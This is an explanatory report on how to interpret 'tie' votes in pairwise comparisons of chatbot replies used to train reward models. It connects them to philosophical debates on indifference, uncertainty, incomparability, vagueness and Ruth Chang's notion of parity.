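# What a tie signals: indifference, uncertainty, incomparability or parity

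## The tie label and its four readings

In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two options is better. Psychologists, economists and market researchers use such comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two things than to score each one. Developers of AI chatbots also use them, on a very large scale. A rater reads a prompt and two replies and clicks on the better reply, and the developer uses many such clicks to teach the chatbot what people like. Many of the rating interfaces also have a button marked "tie", "equal" or "no preference".

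Suppose a user has asked a chatbot for comments on a draft job application. Reply A is thorough but blunt, and reply B is kind but brief. A rater compares them and clicks "tie". The dataset records the same *tie label* whatever her reason. She may think the replies are equally good, or she may have no idea which is better. She may think that they can't be compared at all, or that they are comparable in some looser way than "better", "worse" or "equal" allows.

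Ties are common enough for their ambiguity to matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) counted them in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website (now LMArena) where visitors compare the replies of two anonymous chatbots. For the median pair of models, 11.4% of votes were ties. The figure was 21.1% for nearly evenly matched pairs.

### Four states of mind

*Indifference* means that the rater regards A and B as exactly equally good. In her judgment, A's thoroughness and B's kindness balance out. Suppose someone corrects a small mistake in A, such as a misspelled company name, to produce A+. Since A+ is a little better than A, a rater who was indifferent between A and B has to prefer A+ to B. Philosophers use this requirement, called the small-improvement test, to check whether a tie is indifference.

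*Uncertainty* means that one reply is better by the rater's own standards, or the two are equal, but she does not know which. For example, reply A may contain advice about what employers look for that she cannot check. More time or information could give her the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes such a gap as resolvable in exactly one way, because the rater may already have a complete preference that she has not yet identified.

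*Incomparability* means that no positive comparison holds between replies A and B. Neither is better, and they are not equally good. "Positive" excludes statements such as "A is not better than B", which is true of incomparable replies but does not rank them. Further facts about the replies would not help, because the rater is not missing any. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids in Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

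*Parity* is the philosopher Ruth Chang's proposal for a fourth relation, alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good". Two options on a par can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents her example of the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative than the other, and their fields are too different to call them equally creative, but it still makes sense to compare them. Replies A and B might be on a par as feedback on a job application. Philosophers disagree about whether parity exists.

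These four readings do not cover every possibility. A rater may not have made up her mind, with nothing settling in advance which way she will go. This looks like incomparability because no comparison holds yet, but a little reflection might produce one. John Broome and other philosophers add another possibility, that "better than" is vague, like "bald". On their view, it is neither true nor false of some borderline pairs that A is better than B, and people mistake these pairs for incomparable ones.

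A reading of a tie can be right only relative to a standard. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, points out that one stick can be greater than another in length but not in mass, and that "greater, full stop" makes no sense. Similarly, reply A may be clearly more thorough than reply B but clearly less kind, which makes it hard to say which is more *helpful*. Raters also do not share a meaning for that word. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that one annotator may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. So a rater who marks a tie on "helpful" may still have a clear preference under another rater's meaning of the word.

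### Two troublesome words

Much of the literature on the third and fourth readings calls the options "incommensurable", a word with at least two meanings. It began with the Pythagoreans, who found that no whole-number ratio relates the side of a square to its diagonal. Chang stays close to that origin and applies the word to values that lack a common unit of measurement, as does the encyclopedia entry on preferences. The same encyclopedia's entry on incommensurable values instead applies it to two options when neither is better and they are not equally good.

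Two options can be comparable even if they lack a common measure. A person can be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal without having a unit for how much better it is, and she would not click "tie". To avoid confusing incomparability with the lack of a common measure, this report uses "incommensurable" only in titles from here on. "Incomparable" means that no positive comparison holds, and "on a par" means Chang's relation. If Chang is right, a rater who finds that A is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to B has not shown that the two are incomparable, since they could be on a par.

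*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference from conflict. It models a person who judges by several priorities at once and can answer a comparison in four ways: prefer one, prefer the other, indifference or conflict. The model adds up the evidence for each side separately. If thoroughness counts 0.4 in favour of A and kindness counts 0.4 in favour of B, the total is large and the difference is zero, so the model classes the rater as conflicted. If each counts only 0.02, the difference is still zero but the total is small, so the model classes her as indifferent. The paper illustrates indifference with a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and conflict with a choice between one's mother and 1,000 strangers.

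That distinction is sensible, but it divides cases differently from the one above. A rater whose strong reasons on both sides balance exactly is indifferent in the sense used here but conflicted in theirs. She counts as indifferent here because any improvement to either reply would tip the balance, however much she agonised beforehand.

### Clicks that fit none of the four

Some ties mean that the rater thinks both replies are bad. This judges each reply against a standard and leaves open whether one is worse than the other. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied a release of 140,000 conversations, lists "both bad" as an outcome separate from "tie". Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a system with "both good" and "both bad" but no plain tie, so a rater who finds two middling replies equal has to call them both good or both bad. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*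 (2025), a dataset of human preferences, reserve "neither response is valid" for egregious failures, so the rater must pick one if both replies are merely flawed.

The score for a "both bad" vote also varies. A poster in the forum thread *Human level representation?* quoted scoring code in which a tie and a "both bad" vote each give a model half a win. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database built on the later Arena release, scores a tie as half a win but "both bad" as zero, the same as a loss.

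The "cannot judge" option is the closest thing to a button for uncertainty. In an early experiment that had one, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors could pick a clip, click "tie" or click "can't tell". The paper describes a tie as a judgment that the clips are equally good, but contractors were instructed to click "tie" if the clips "look about the same". These differ because two clips can look about the same to someone who has missed the difference. The Atari instructions also asked contractors to keep "can't tell" to a minimum unless they were truly confused, which probably led some who were uncertain to click "tie" or guess instead.

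Other designs use one label for both confident judgments and uncertainty. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose "tie" when two responses were equally good, but they had a single label, "both bad / cannot judge", for responses that were wrong and for items they could not assess.

Finally, the rater may not care, or may want to finish the batch. Not caring is different from indifference, because a rater with no interest in a stranger's job application can still see, if she looks, that one reply is better. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research into "non-attitudes", answers that people give without holding an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In Philip Converse's classic 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave effectively random answers. Time pressure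 also encourages snap judgments.

Incentives differ between platforms, so an interpretation of ties on one may not hold on another. LMArena does not pay its voters and tells them there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure. Some unsure visitors presumably leave without voting, though others can still click "tie". Uncertainty may therefore explain a smaller share of LMArena's ties than of ties from paid raters who must answer every item.

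### What a utility function needs

Researchers use the comparisons to build a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to options the person prefers. In its simplest form, only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 represent a ranking of three replies just as well as scores of 1, 50 and 1,000.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person's preferences over a finite set of options have a utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive. *Completeness* requires that for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* requires that if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then she finds C at least as good as A.

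A utility function requires complete preferences because any number is greater than, less than or equal to any other. If A and B are incomparable, any numbers assigned to them imply a comparison that the rater rejects. Parity causes the same problem because it is a fourth relation, and numbers have only three. Under uncertainty, a utility function may exist, but the rater does not know it well enough to report it.

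Ties can fail to be transitive. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who compares them will report a tie every time. If every tie meant indifference, transitivity would make the unsweetened cup exactly as good as the cup with 999 grains, and a drinker who prefers unsweetened coffee will deny that. At least some of her ties must therefore mean that she could not detect a difference.

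An easy way to secure completeness is to remove the tie button, which gives the rater a *forced choice* between A and B. Some economists treat preference as nothing more than a pattern of choice, so for them a forced choice guarantees completeness. Philosophers more commonly hold that a preference is a judgment that explains the choice, and a rater who is forced to choose may not have made such a judgment.

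Doubts about completeness go back to the founders of modern utility theory. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, quote John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern granting that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can state neither a preference nor equal desirability. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory without the assumption, which he thought "perhaps the most questionable" of utility theory's axioms. Karni and Vierø also precisely distinguish two kinds of missing preference. A person is indifferent between two options only if everything she prefers to one she also prefers to the other. If she has no preference between the options and this condition fails, they are noncomparable for her.

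### The Bradley–Terry model

Real raters are not perfectly consistent, so the usual method predicts how *likely* they are to choose each option. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the *Bradley–Terry model* the most common basis for learning from such comparisons. Write *u*(A) for the utility of reply A. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}.$$

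If *u*(A) is 1.2 and *u*(B) is 0.7, the difference is 0.5 and the formula gives about 0.62, so raters should choose A about 62 times in 100. The chance is 50% when the utilities are equal and about 88% when A's utility is higher by 2. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that only differences matter, so adding 10 to both utilities leaves every prediction the same.

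To train a *reward model*, developers adjust a neural network until its scores for replies make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

Neither the formula nor the standard dataset has a place for ties. Each entry in the dataset consists of a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply, so researchers have to decide how to count a tie. Christiano and colleagues counted it as half a vote for each clip and discarded "can't tell" answers, which is reasonable if contractors used the two buttons as intended. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between annotators, interprets ties as reflecting "legitimate indifference or equal valuation".

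Many ties may reflect indifference, but the counts from Chatbot Arena cannot confirm this. Ties cluster where two models are evenly matched, as indifference predicts. Uncertainty predicts the same pattern, since small differences are hard to see. Incomparability would also produce it if the raters who picked a winner between incomparable replies split about evenly.

The choice of reading matters for the job application. If the rater was indifferent, a developer can infer without asking her that she prefers A+ to B. If she was uncertain, it may be worth paying for a second look. If the replies are incomparable or on a par, giving each a single number cannot represent her view, and a chatbot trained on such numbers will act on a ranking she never held. Telling these cases apart would require evidence beyond the click.

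## The argument from small improvements

The easiest way to learn more about what a tie means is to ask for another comparison. A rater who has called replies A and B a tie can then compare each of them with A+, the corrected version of A. If she prefers A+ to A but also calls A+ and B a tie, the small improvement did not break the tie, which suggests that she was not indifferent between A and B. Since the 1970s, philosophers have used cases like this to argue that some options are neither better than one another nor equally good.

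### The steps and where they came from

For the two replies, the argument goes like this:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B.
5. Therefore A and B are not equally good.

Step 4 is a form of transitivity. It clearly holds for height, since anyone taller than one of two equally tall people is also taller than the other. Steps 1 and 5 together rule out all three familiar relations between A and B. We call this result a gap. If Chang is right, a gap can be either incomparability or parity.

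According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at the small-improvement argument in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa used it to challenge the completeness assumption in 1974. He imagined a woman who seems indifferent between $1,000 and her virtue. Everyone prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she were indifferent, she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she does not. De Sousa concluded that the alternatives are incomparable.

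The best-known case is Joseph Raz's, from the 1980s. A person can succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equal either, because slightly improving the legal career would not make it better than the musical one. Chang's version adds ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary, and it is hard to believe that this would make the musical career better than the legal one.

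The example works because the careers differ in many ways. Ten dollars barely changes the balance of pros and cons, so whatever made step 1 plausible makes step 3 about as plausible. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) describes this as the strategy behind the argument but rejects the conclusion.

The test can rule out indifference but cannot prove it. Rabinowicz (2009) points out in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that Raz allowed two options to be incomparable even when anything better than one is also better than the other. So the options could be incomparable even if a small improvement to A breaks the tie.

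### Which step to give up

Hardly anyone disputes step 2. Philosophers who appeal to ignorance say nobody is in a position to assert steps 1 and 3 together. Those who appeal to vagueness say the two steps are not definitely true together. Defenders of universal comparability hold that steps 1 to 3 can never all be true, and they usually attribute any appearance that they are to vagueness or loose talk.

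One can also reject step 4. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, shows that the argument works equally well against transitivity. If we assume completeness instead, A and B must be equal, since neither is better. But A+ is better than A and not better than B, so transitivity fails. Steps 1 to 3 show that completeness and transitivity cannot both hold, but not which one to drop.

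The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Someone who prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z will swap X for Y and then Y for Z, ending up with something she likes less than X. Raleigh notes that money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so they are little help in choosing between transitivity and completeness. His own weak intuition favours transitivity.

That intuition seems right about "better" itself. If two replies really are equally good, it is hard to see how fixing one could make it better than it was but not better than the other. Reported ties need not behave this way, as the drinker with 1,000 cups of coffee showed. Raleigh also mentions a study by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter which suggests that a significant majority of people would violate transitivity in hard cases.

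### Ignorance

The simplest reply to Raz, the epistemicist account, is that one career is better or the two are equal, and the person choosing does not know which. Donald Regan argued along these lines in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in accepting steps 1 to 3 together, and should conclude only that she is uncertain how the options compare.

On this account, which step is false depends on the facts that the rater lacks:

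- If A is better than B, step 1 is false, and so is step 3.
- If A and B are equal, step 1 is true and step 3 is false.
- If B is better than A, step 1 is false. Step 3 may be true, because fixing one mistake may not be enough for A+ to catch up with B.

So she can have reasonable doubts about the comparison without any gap between the replies.

More knowledge often does not seem to settle such comparisons, which counts against explaining them by uncertainty. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, say that studying the alternatives and asking friends or experts will not determine whether patriotic duties matter more than duties to one's parents. In Chang's example, someone compares a cup of coffee with a cup of tea by how good they taste to her. She finds neither better, and she still does not find the tea better when it is slightly more fragrant. She is the authority on how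 they taste to her, so hidden facts are a less likely explanation.

These answers limit the ignorance account without refuting it. People can misjudge even their own tastes, particularly when the differences are small, and a rater may well lack facts about what employers want. The account is harder to believe when she knows everything relevant about the replies and still cannot say how much kindness makes up for a loss of thoroughness. Calling that ignorance assumes that there is an exact exchange rate between the two and that she has failed to discover it.

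### Vagueness

Perhaps no exact rate exists, because "more helpful than" is vague in the way "bald" is, and counting a borderline man's hairs will not settle whether he is bald.

Broome and Rabinowicz both use supervaluationism to make this precise. On this view, a vague expression can be made exact in several acceptable ways, called sharpenings. A sentence is definitely true if it is true on all sharpenings, definitely false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate.

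Suppose that reply A scores 8 for thoroughness and 4 for kindness, and reply B scores 4 and 8. Fixing the mistake raises A's thoroughness to 8.2. Helpfulness is a weighted average of the two qualities, and any weight on thoroughness from 40% to 60% is an acceptable sharpening. Three of these sharpenings give the following scores:

| Weight on thoroughness | A | A+ | B | Steps that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
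| 45% | 5.80 | 5.89 | 6.20 | 1 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 6.10 | 6.00 | 3 |
| 55% | 6.20 | 6.31 | 5.80 | 1 and 3 |

A+ beats A in every row, so step 2 is definitely true. Steps 1 and 3 are never true in the same row, so the argument fails in every row. But neither step is false in every row, which explains why each can look acceptable on its own. Every sharpening also ranks the replies completely, so there is definitely no gap in the ranking, even though the comparison of A with B is indeterminate.

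In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Chang objects that hard choices differ from borderline cases in how they can be resolved. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can settle the question by stipulating that he is, but someone choosing between investment banking and interior design cannot settle which career is better by stipulating that banking is. Chang calls what stipulation leaves unresolved "resolutional remainder" and thinks that vagueness cannot explain it.

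Dorr and colleagues, responding to earlier versions of this objection, ask readers to imagine careers that improve by tiny steps from bad to good. "Good career" is as vague as any expression, because no single cent of salary seems to make the difference. But stipulating where the good careers begin is no more satisfying than stipulating that a career in law is better than one in music. This reply is strong because baldness suited Chang's purpose only in that very little depends on it, and the sense that a question remains open after stipulation may come from the importance of the choice.

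### Broome's collapsing principle

Broome makes a bolder claim, that vagueness leaves no room for gaps at all. His argument, published in 1997, depends on what he called the *collapsing principle*:

> If it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y.

The idea is that X could still be the better one and Y could not. This advantage seems enough to make X better.

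The argument that the principle would rule out gaps compares a fixed reply A with a series of versions of B, from useless to superb. Suppose some versions in the middle definitely have a gap with A, and let B₁ be one of them. Because "better than A" is vague, this middle zone has no sharp upper edge. There must then be a version B₂, better than B₁, for which it is indeterminate whether it is better than A or still has a gap with A.

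A is definitely not better than B₂. If it were, it would also be better than B₁, which is worse than B₂, but B₁ is supposed to be in the zone of gaps, where neither option is better than the other. It is not false that B₂ is better than A, because B₂ is a borderline case. The collapsing principle then implies that B₂ is better than A, which contradicts its being a borderline case. Broome thinks nobody can deny that "better" is vague, so he gives up the zone of gaps and concludes that there is only vagueness between the versions of B that are clearly worse than A and those that are clearly better.

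Even if the principle is true, the argument excludes only *definite* gaps, as Rabinowicz observes. For some pairs, it could still be indeterminate whether there is a gap.

Erik Carlson gave a counterexample to the collapsing principle. He imagined two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are alike except that Alf has rhetorical skills. Such skills certainly do not make anyone a worse philosopher, but it is indeterminate whether they make anyone a better one. So Beth is definitely not better than Alf, and it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. The collapsing principle wrongly implies that Alf is definitely better.

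Johan Gustafsson's example has the same structure. Two cavaliers differ only in their hair. One is definitely not bald and the other is borderline bald. A good cavalier must not be bald, but his hair does not otherwise matter. The borderline man is definitely not the better cavalier. Whether the other man is better depends on whether the borderline man counts as bald, which is indeterminate.

These cases refute the principle as Broome stated it. But Rabinowicz noticed that in Carlson's case it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth or *equal* to her, while Broome's argument needs the principle for cases where either X is better than Y or there is a gap between them. A weaker principle, which concludes only that X is better than Y or equally good, avoids counterexamples of this kind and would still exclude gaps. Broome does not use it because he sees no independent reason to believe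 it.

Rabinowicz's own counterexample comes from population ethics. Many people think that adding a person whose well-being falls within a certain range makes the world neither better nor worse. If the new person's well-being is at the vague upper boundary of that range, the addition definitely does not make the world worse, but it is indeterminate whether it makes the world better or leaves a gap. Someone who denies that gaps exist will not accept this description, so the example cannot persuade Broome. It mainly shows that someone who believes in gaps need not accept the principle.

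Rabinowicz also has a model in which gaps and vagueness coexist. In this model, one option is better than another if every permissible preference ordering ranks it higher. If some permissible orderings favour one option and others favour the other, there is a gap. Vagueness arises because it can be indeterminate which orderings are permissible.

For the two replies, suppose that weights on thoroughness from 40% to 60% are definitely permissible and weights from 60% to 65% are borderline. A beats B only when the weight is above 50%, so A and B definitely have a gap. If A's thoroughness is cut to 6.4, it beats B only when the weight is above 62.5%. The shortened reply is definitely not better than B, because the definitely permissible weights all favour B. Whether B is better depends on whether the borderline weights above 62.5% are permissible, which is indeterminate. This combination is coherent,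 although the collapsing principle forbids it.

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome accepts that the principle is not always true. An example by Luke Elson convinced him. Elson prefers holidays in large countries but otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is borderline. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, and the principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland. But that would be true only if France were definitely large. Broome calls the example highly contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases.

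He now relies more on a puzzle about choice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French forces. Suppose one day the student could leave by a fairly safe route, but he stays. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. He ends up with a dangerous journey when he could have had a safer one.

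If staying is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to either journey, each choice was permissible, and it is hard to say where he went wrong. If the comparisons are vague instead, then on every sharpening either the safer journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous one. So he definitely made a wrong choice, though there may be no fact about which choice it was.

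This result is attractive, but it supports vagueness only if the student must have done something wrong. He may simply have changed his mind overnight, and Broome himself once thought the student did nothing wrong. It is also awkward for Broome that, on the vagueness view, the pair of choices is wrong even when we cannot say which one was the mistake.

### The case for universal comparability

Dorr and colleagues defend completeness for every comparative expression in ordinary language, including "better", "funnier" and "more helpful". According to their principle, Comparability, if two things can be assessed for some quality, one of them has at least as much of it as the other. The principle doesn't cover whether the square root of two is taller than the Eiffel Tower, because a number can't be assessed for height. But it implies that one of Raz's two careers is at least as good as the other.

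Part of their evidence is how people reason. The inference from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is better" sounds valid. If the papers could be incomparable, the first sentence could be true and the second false, so the inference should sound like a mistake, as similar inferences do with other relations. For example, nobody infers from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that your computer is part of my carburettor.

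A defender of gaps might say that comparatives presuppose that the things compared are comparable, so speakers reason as if they were. Dorr and colleagues reply that such presuppositions usually carry over into "if" sentences. For example, "if Ryan's Ferrari broke down" presupposes that Ryan has a Ferrari. But a speaker can naturally say of two papers with quite different strengths, "even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A minus", and nobody objects that the speaker has assumed the papers are comparable.

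Their second argument assumes that small-improvement cases exist in order to argue against them. It uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if X is good and Y is not good, X is better than Y. If small-improvement cases exist, they should be everywhere, because for any reply and a slightly better version of it, someone can find a third reply with quite different virtues that has a gap with both.

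If we improve a bad reply one correction at a time until it is good, at some point a single correction takes it from not good (X) to good (X+). No reply Y can have a gap with both X and X+, because if Y is good, it is better than X, and if Y is not good, X+ is better than Y. Small-improvement cases therefore cannot occur at this point.

One could accept an exception at the boundary of "good", but the same reasoning would require exceptions at the boundaries of "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best". Nothing in the intuitions about lawyers and clarinettists suggests that they fail at these boundaries.

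The argument assumes that even a borderline reply is either good or not good, which some philosophers of vagueness deny. Defenders of gaps can also reject Strong Monotonicity. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) responds to the arguments that rest on this principle and defends the possibility of gaps. The drawback of rejecting the principle is that a good reply can then fail to be better than one that is not good. That sounds absurd when one reply is excellent and the other useless. It is easier to accept for replies near the boundary, but "any good reply is better than any reply that isn't" still sounds like a truism.

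In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl assume Comparability and derive further controversial conclusions from it. They acknowledge that readers who reject those conclusions may treat them as more evidence against Comparability.

If there are no gaps, something else must explain why Raz's example is so persuasive. Dorr and colleagues think that vagueness is a large part of it. They also suggest that people change their standard of precision halfway through the argument. The chair of a hiring committee can say that two candidates have equally good CVs without claiming that one more teaching job would have made either CV the better one. On this coarse standard the lawyer and the clarinettist are equal, and ten dollars makes no difference, so steps 1 and 3 are true. Comparing the clarinettist's career with the same career plus ten dollars brings in a finer standard, which makes step 2 true,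 but no single standard makes all three steps true.

This explanation fits the tie button well. A rater who clicks "tie" probably means it loosely, like the committee chair, and comparing A with A+ prompts her to be more exact.

Even if Comparability is true of "better" and "likes more", it may not apply to everything that economists call a preference. Rabinowicz treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and a person can lack a disposition to choose either of two things, whatever rules govern comparative words.

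### What a surviving tie would show

In the test, a rater marks A and B as a tie, prefers A+ to A, and marks A+ and B as a tie. These clicks differ from the argument's premises, because Step 1 requires that neither reply *is* better, while her first click records only that she did not name a winner.

If she is ignorant, the clicks show that she did not know A and B were equal. Had she known, she could have worked out that A+ was better than B. But A and B may still be equal in fact. A+ would then be better than B by one corrected mistake, but she would have been too unsure of the comparison to say so.

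If "more helpful" is vague, the clicks are evidence that A and B are not definitely equal by her standards. She may still rank them on each sharpening, meaning each way of making the term precise. But she has no reason to prefer one sharpening to the others, so a developer who fits a single set of utilities chooses one for her.

For someone who believes in gaps, if the clicks reflect her considered view, they can support the conclusion that neither A nor B is better and the two are not equal. The clicks cannot show whether A and B are incomparable or on a par. Dorr and colleagues would not conclude that there is a gap, however many ties survived, and would take the ties as signs of vagueness or a coarse standard. Someone who gives up transitivity could even say she was indifferent both times.

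Alternatively, she may have noticed the correction when A and A+ were side by side, but missed it or thought it too small to report when comparing A+ with B. Discrimination thresholds like these can produce a tie even when she has a complete set of utilities.

Making the improvement larger helps with thresholds but doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. In the example with weights from 40% to 60%, A's thoroughness has to rise from 8 to more than 10 before A beats B on every sharpening. A believer in gaps can treat this range as the permissible weights, and an epistemicist can treat it as the range containing the unknown true weight. On all three views, the tie should break at the same point. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* explores whether much larger improvements give a more promising argument for incomparability.

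Giving the rater more information is a better way to separate some of these views. A developer could show her what employers in that field say about long and short applications, then ask her to compare A and B again. If she was missing such facts, some of her ties should turn into preferences. Ties that come from vagueness or a gap should mostly remain.

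## The argument for parity as a fourth relation

Suppose replies A and B remain tied after a small improvement to one of them and after we get more information, and that the tie reflects a real gap. Most philosophers who believe in gaps would call the replies incomparable. That follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and argues that it is false.

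The assumption that comparable things must be better than, worse than or as good as one another is easy to make because a parallel claim holds for length, weight and other quantities. One stick must be longer than, shorter than or as long as another. Chang thinks philosophers on every side have carried this over to value without argument. Those who appeal to ignorance assume that one of the three relations holds and we don't know which. Those who appeal to vagueness assume that it is indeterminate which one holds. Believers in incomparability assume that two things can't be compared if none of the three holds.

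For Chang, two things are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, and philosophers can disagree about how many positive relations there are. A critic could object that she is only changing the meaning of "incomparable". If the word simply means "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good", her view is false by definition. She replies by imagining people who recognise only "better" and "worse", and who therefore call two equally good things incomparable. We would think they had overlooked a relation, so our idea of comparability does not seem to depend on a fixed list.

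### The chaining argument

Chang argues for parity by elimination. She first uses the small-improvement argument to show that in some pairs, neither item is better and the two are not equally good. She then gives the chaining argument for the claim that some of these pairs are still comparable. Finally, she rejects the suggestion that these pairs are merely borderline cases.

Her example is again Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor, and improve him slightly in one respect at a time until he is as creative as Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the argument in steps much like these:

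1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is more creative.
3. A chain of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next by a small change in one respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the chain, he is comparable with that sculptor's neighbours.
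5. Therefore Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
6. None of the three familiar relations holds between them, so a fourth one does.

Step 4 applies Chang's Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. She finds it hard to believe that a slight change in a single respect could make two comparable things incomparable.

For the job application, the chain could start with a blunt reply that makes one trivial point and is clearly worse than reply B. Adding useful comments one by one eventually turns the blunt reply into A. If no single comment can make the reply incomparable with B, then A and B are comparable.

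Chang's argument does not rely on comparability being transitive. If it did, Chang could skip the chain and infer that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable because Talentlessi is comparable with both. But two incomparable things could both be better than a third, so the assumption would be controversial.

Chang admits that a small change can sometimes make incomparable things comparable. Some economists hold that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, so they rank one situation above another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Suppose Ann and Ben have well-being of 10 and 9 in one situation, and 9 and 10 in another. By this rule, the situations are incomparable. But if Ann's well-being in the second situation rises from 9 to 10, the second becomes better than the first.

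Chang therefore restricts her principle to comparisons in which we can balance the different considerations against each other. She also excludes chains in which a small change introduces a new consideration. In her example, a lawyer's salary rises gradually from $82,000 to $515,600 and at some point puts the lawyer in the upper class. She replies that some chains have no such point and that she needs only one such chain.

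### Is it a sorites?

The chaining argument has the same form as a sorites argument, which moves from a clear truth to an absurd conclusion by many small steps that each seem plausible. For example, one could argue that a person with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes anyone rich, so a person with £1 million is not rich. This argument fails because "rich" is vague.

Chang anticipates this problem and points out that some arguments of this form are sound. For example, 0 is a natural number and adding 1 to a natural number gives another, so every number we reach by repeatedly adding 1 is a natural number. The question is whether "comparable" is vague. She suggests that it may not be, since two things do not seem to be more or less comparable, but she concedes that this may not settle the matter.

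Chang relies more on her arguments that hard comparisons are not borderline cases. Suppose it is definitely false that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, less creative, or equally creative. Anyone who says it is indeterminate whether the two are comparable must then accept that a fourth relation might hold between them, and so that parity is possible.

Elson accepts for the sake of argument that the two artists are not a borderline case, but replies that the vagueness could lie elsewhere in the chain. Perhaps Mozart is clearly better than the sculptors near Talentlessi and clearly incomparable with those near Michelangelo, with a blurred boundary in between. For a sculptor near that boundary, it would be indeterminate whether he is worse than Mozart or incomparable with him, and no fourth relation would be involved. Similarly, a billionaire is clearly rich, but it is still vague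 where wealth begins, so one more pound never seems to make anyone rich. Step 4 would seem true for the same reason.

If the boundary is sharp, some single improvement makes a sculptor incomparable with Mozart. The argument is then not a sorites, but step 4 just denies that the boundary exists. Only people who already reject a sharp boundary will accept that step.

Elson does not claim to have refuted parity, or even to have shown that the argument is definitely a sorites. We know the argument about wealth is wrong because millionaires are obviously rich, but it is not obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

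### Does it beg the question?

Henrik Andersson, in *Parity and Comparability* (2016), objects that Chang's principle may beg the question and that it leaves very little room for incomparability. Chang thinks an excellent example of one kind is almost always comparable with a terrible example of another. Small steps can therefore connect most pairs to a clear comparison, and the principle would make those pairs comparable. The exceptions would be cases like Ann and Ben's, where we cannot balance the considerations.

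A premise does not beg the question merely because an opponent has to reject it. People with no opinion about parity also find step 4 plausible. But anyone who believes in incomparability can accept Elson's explanation of why it seems plausible, so its plausibility is weak evidence for parity.

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, argues that small steps can change the kind of comparison involved. Suppose one career scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, while another scores 5 and 10. Chang's chain could start with a career that scores 1 for salary and 5 for environment, then raise the salary score in small steps. At first the second career is better in both respects, so comparing the two doesn't require weighing salary against environment. Once the salary score passes 5, each career is better in one respect and the comparison does require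 weighing. Believers in incomparability dispute whether such weighing is possible.

Chang could start the chain higher, with a career that pays more than the second one but is still clearly worse overall. Boot replies that if this career pays only a few cents more, we can ignore the money and don't have to weigh anything. If the extra pay is significant, someone who believes in incomparability can accept that this career is worse and still deny that the two well-matched careers are comparable.

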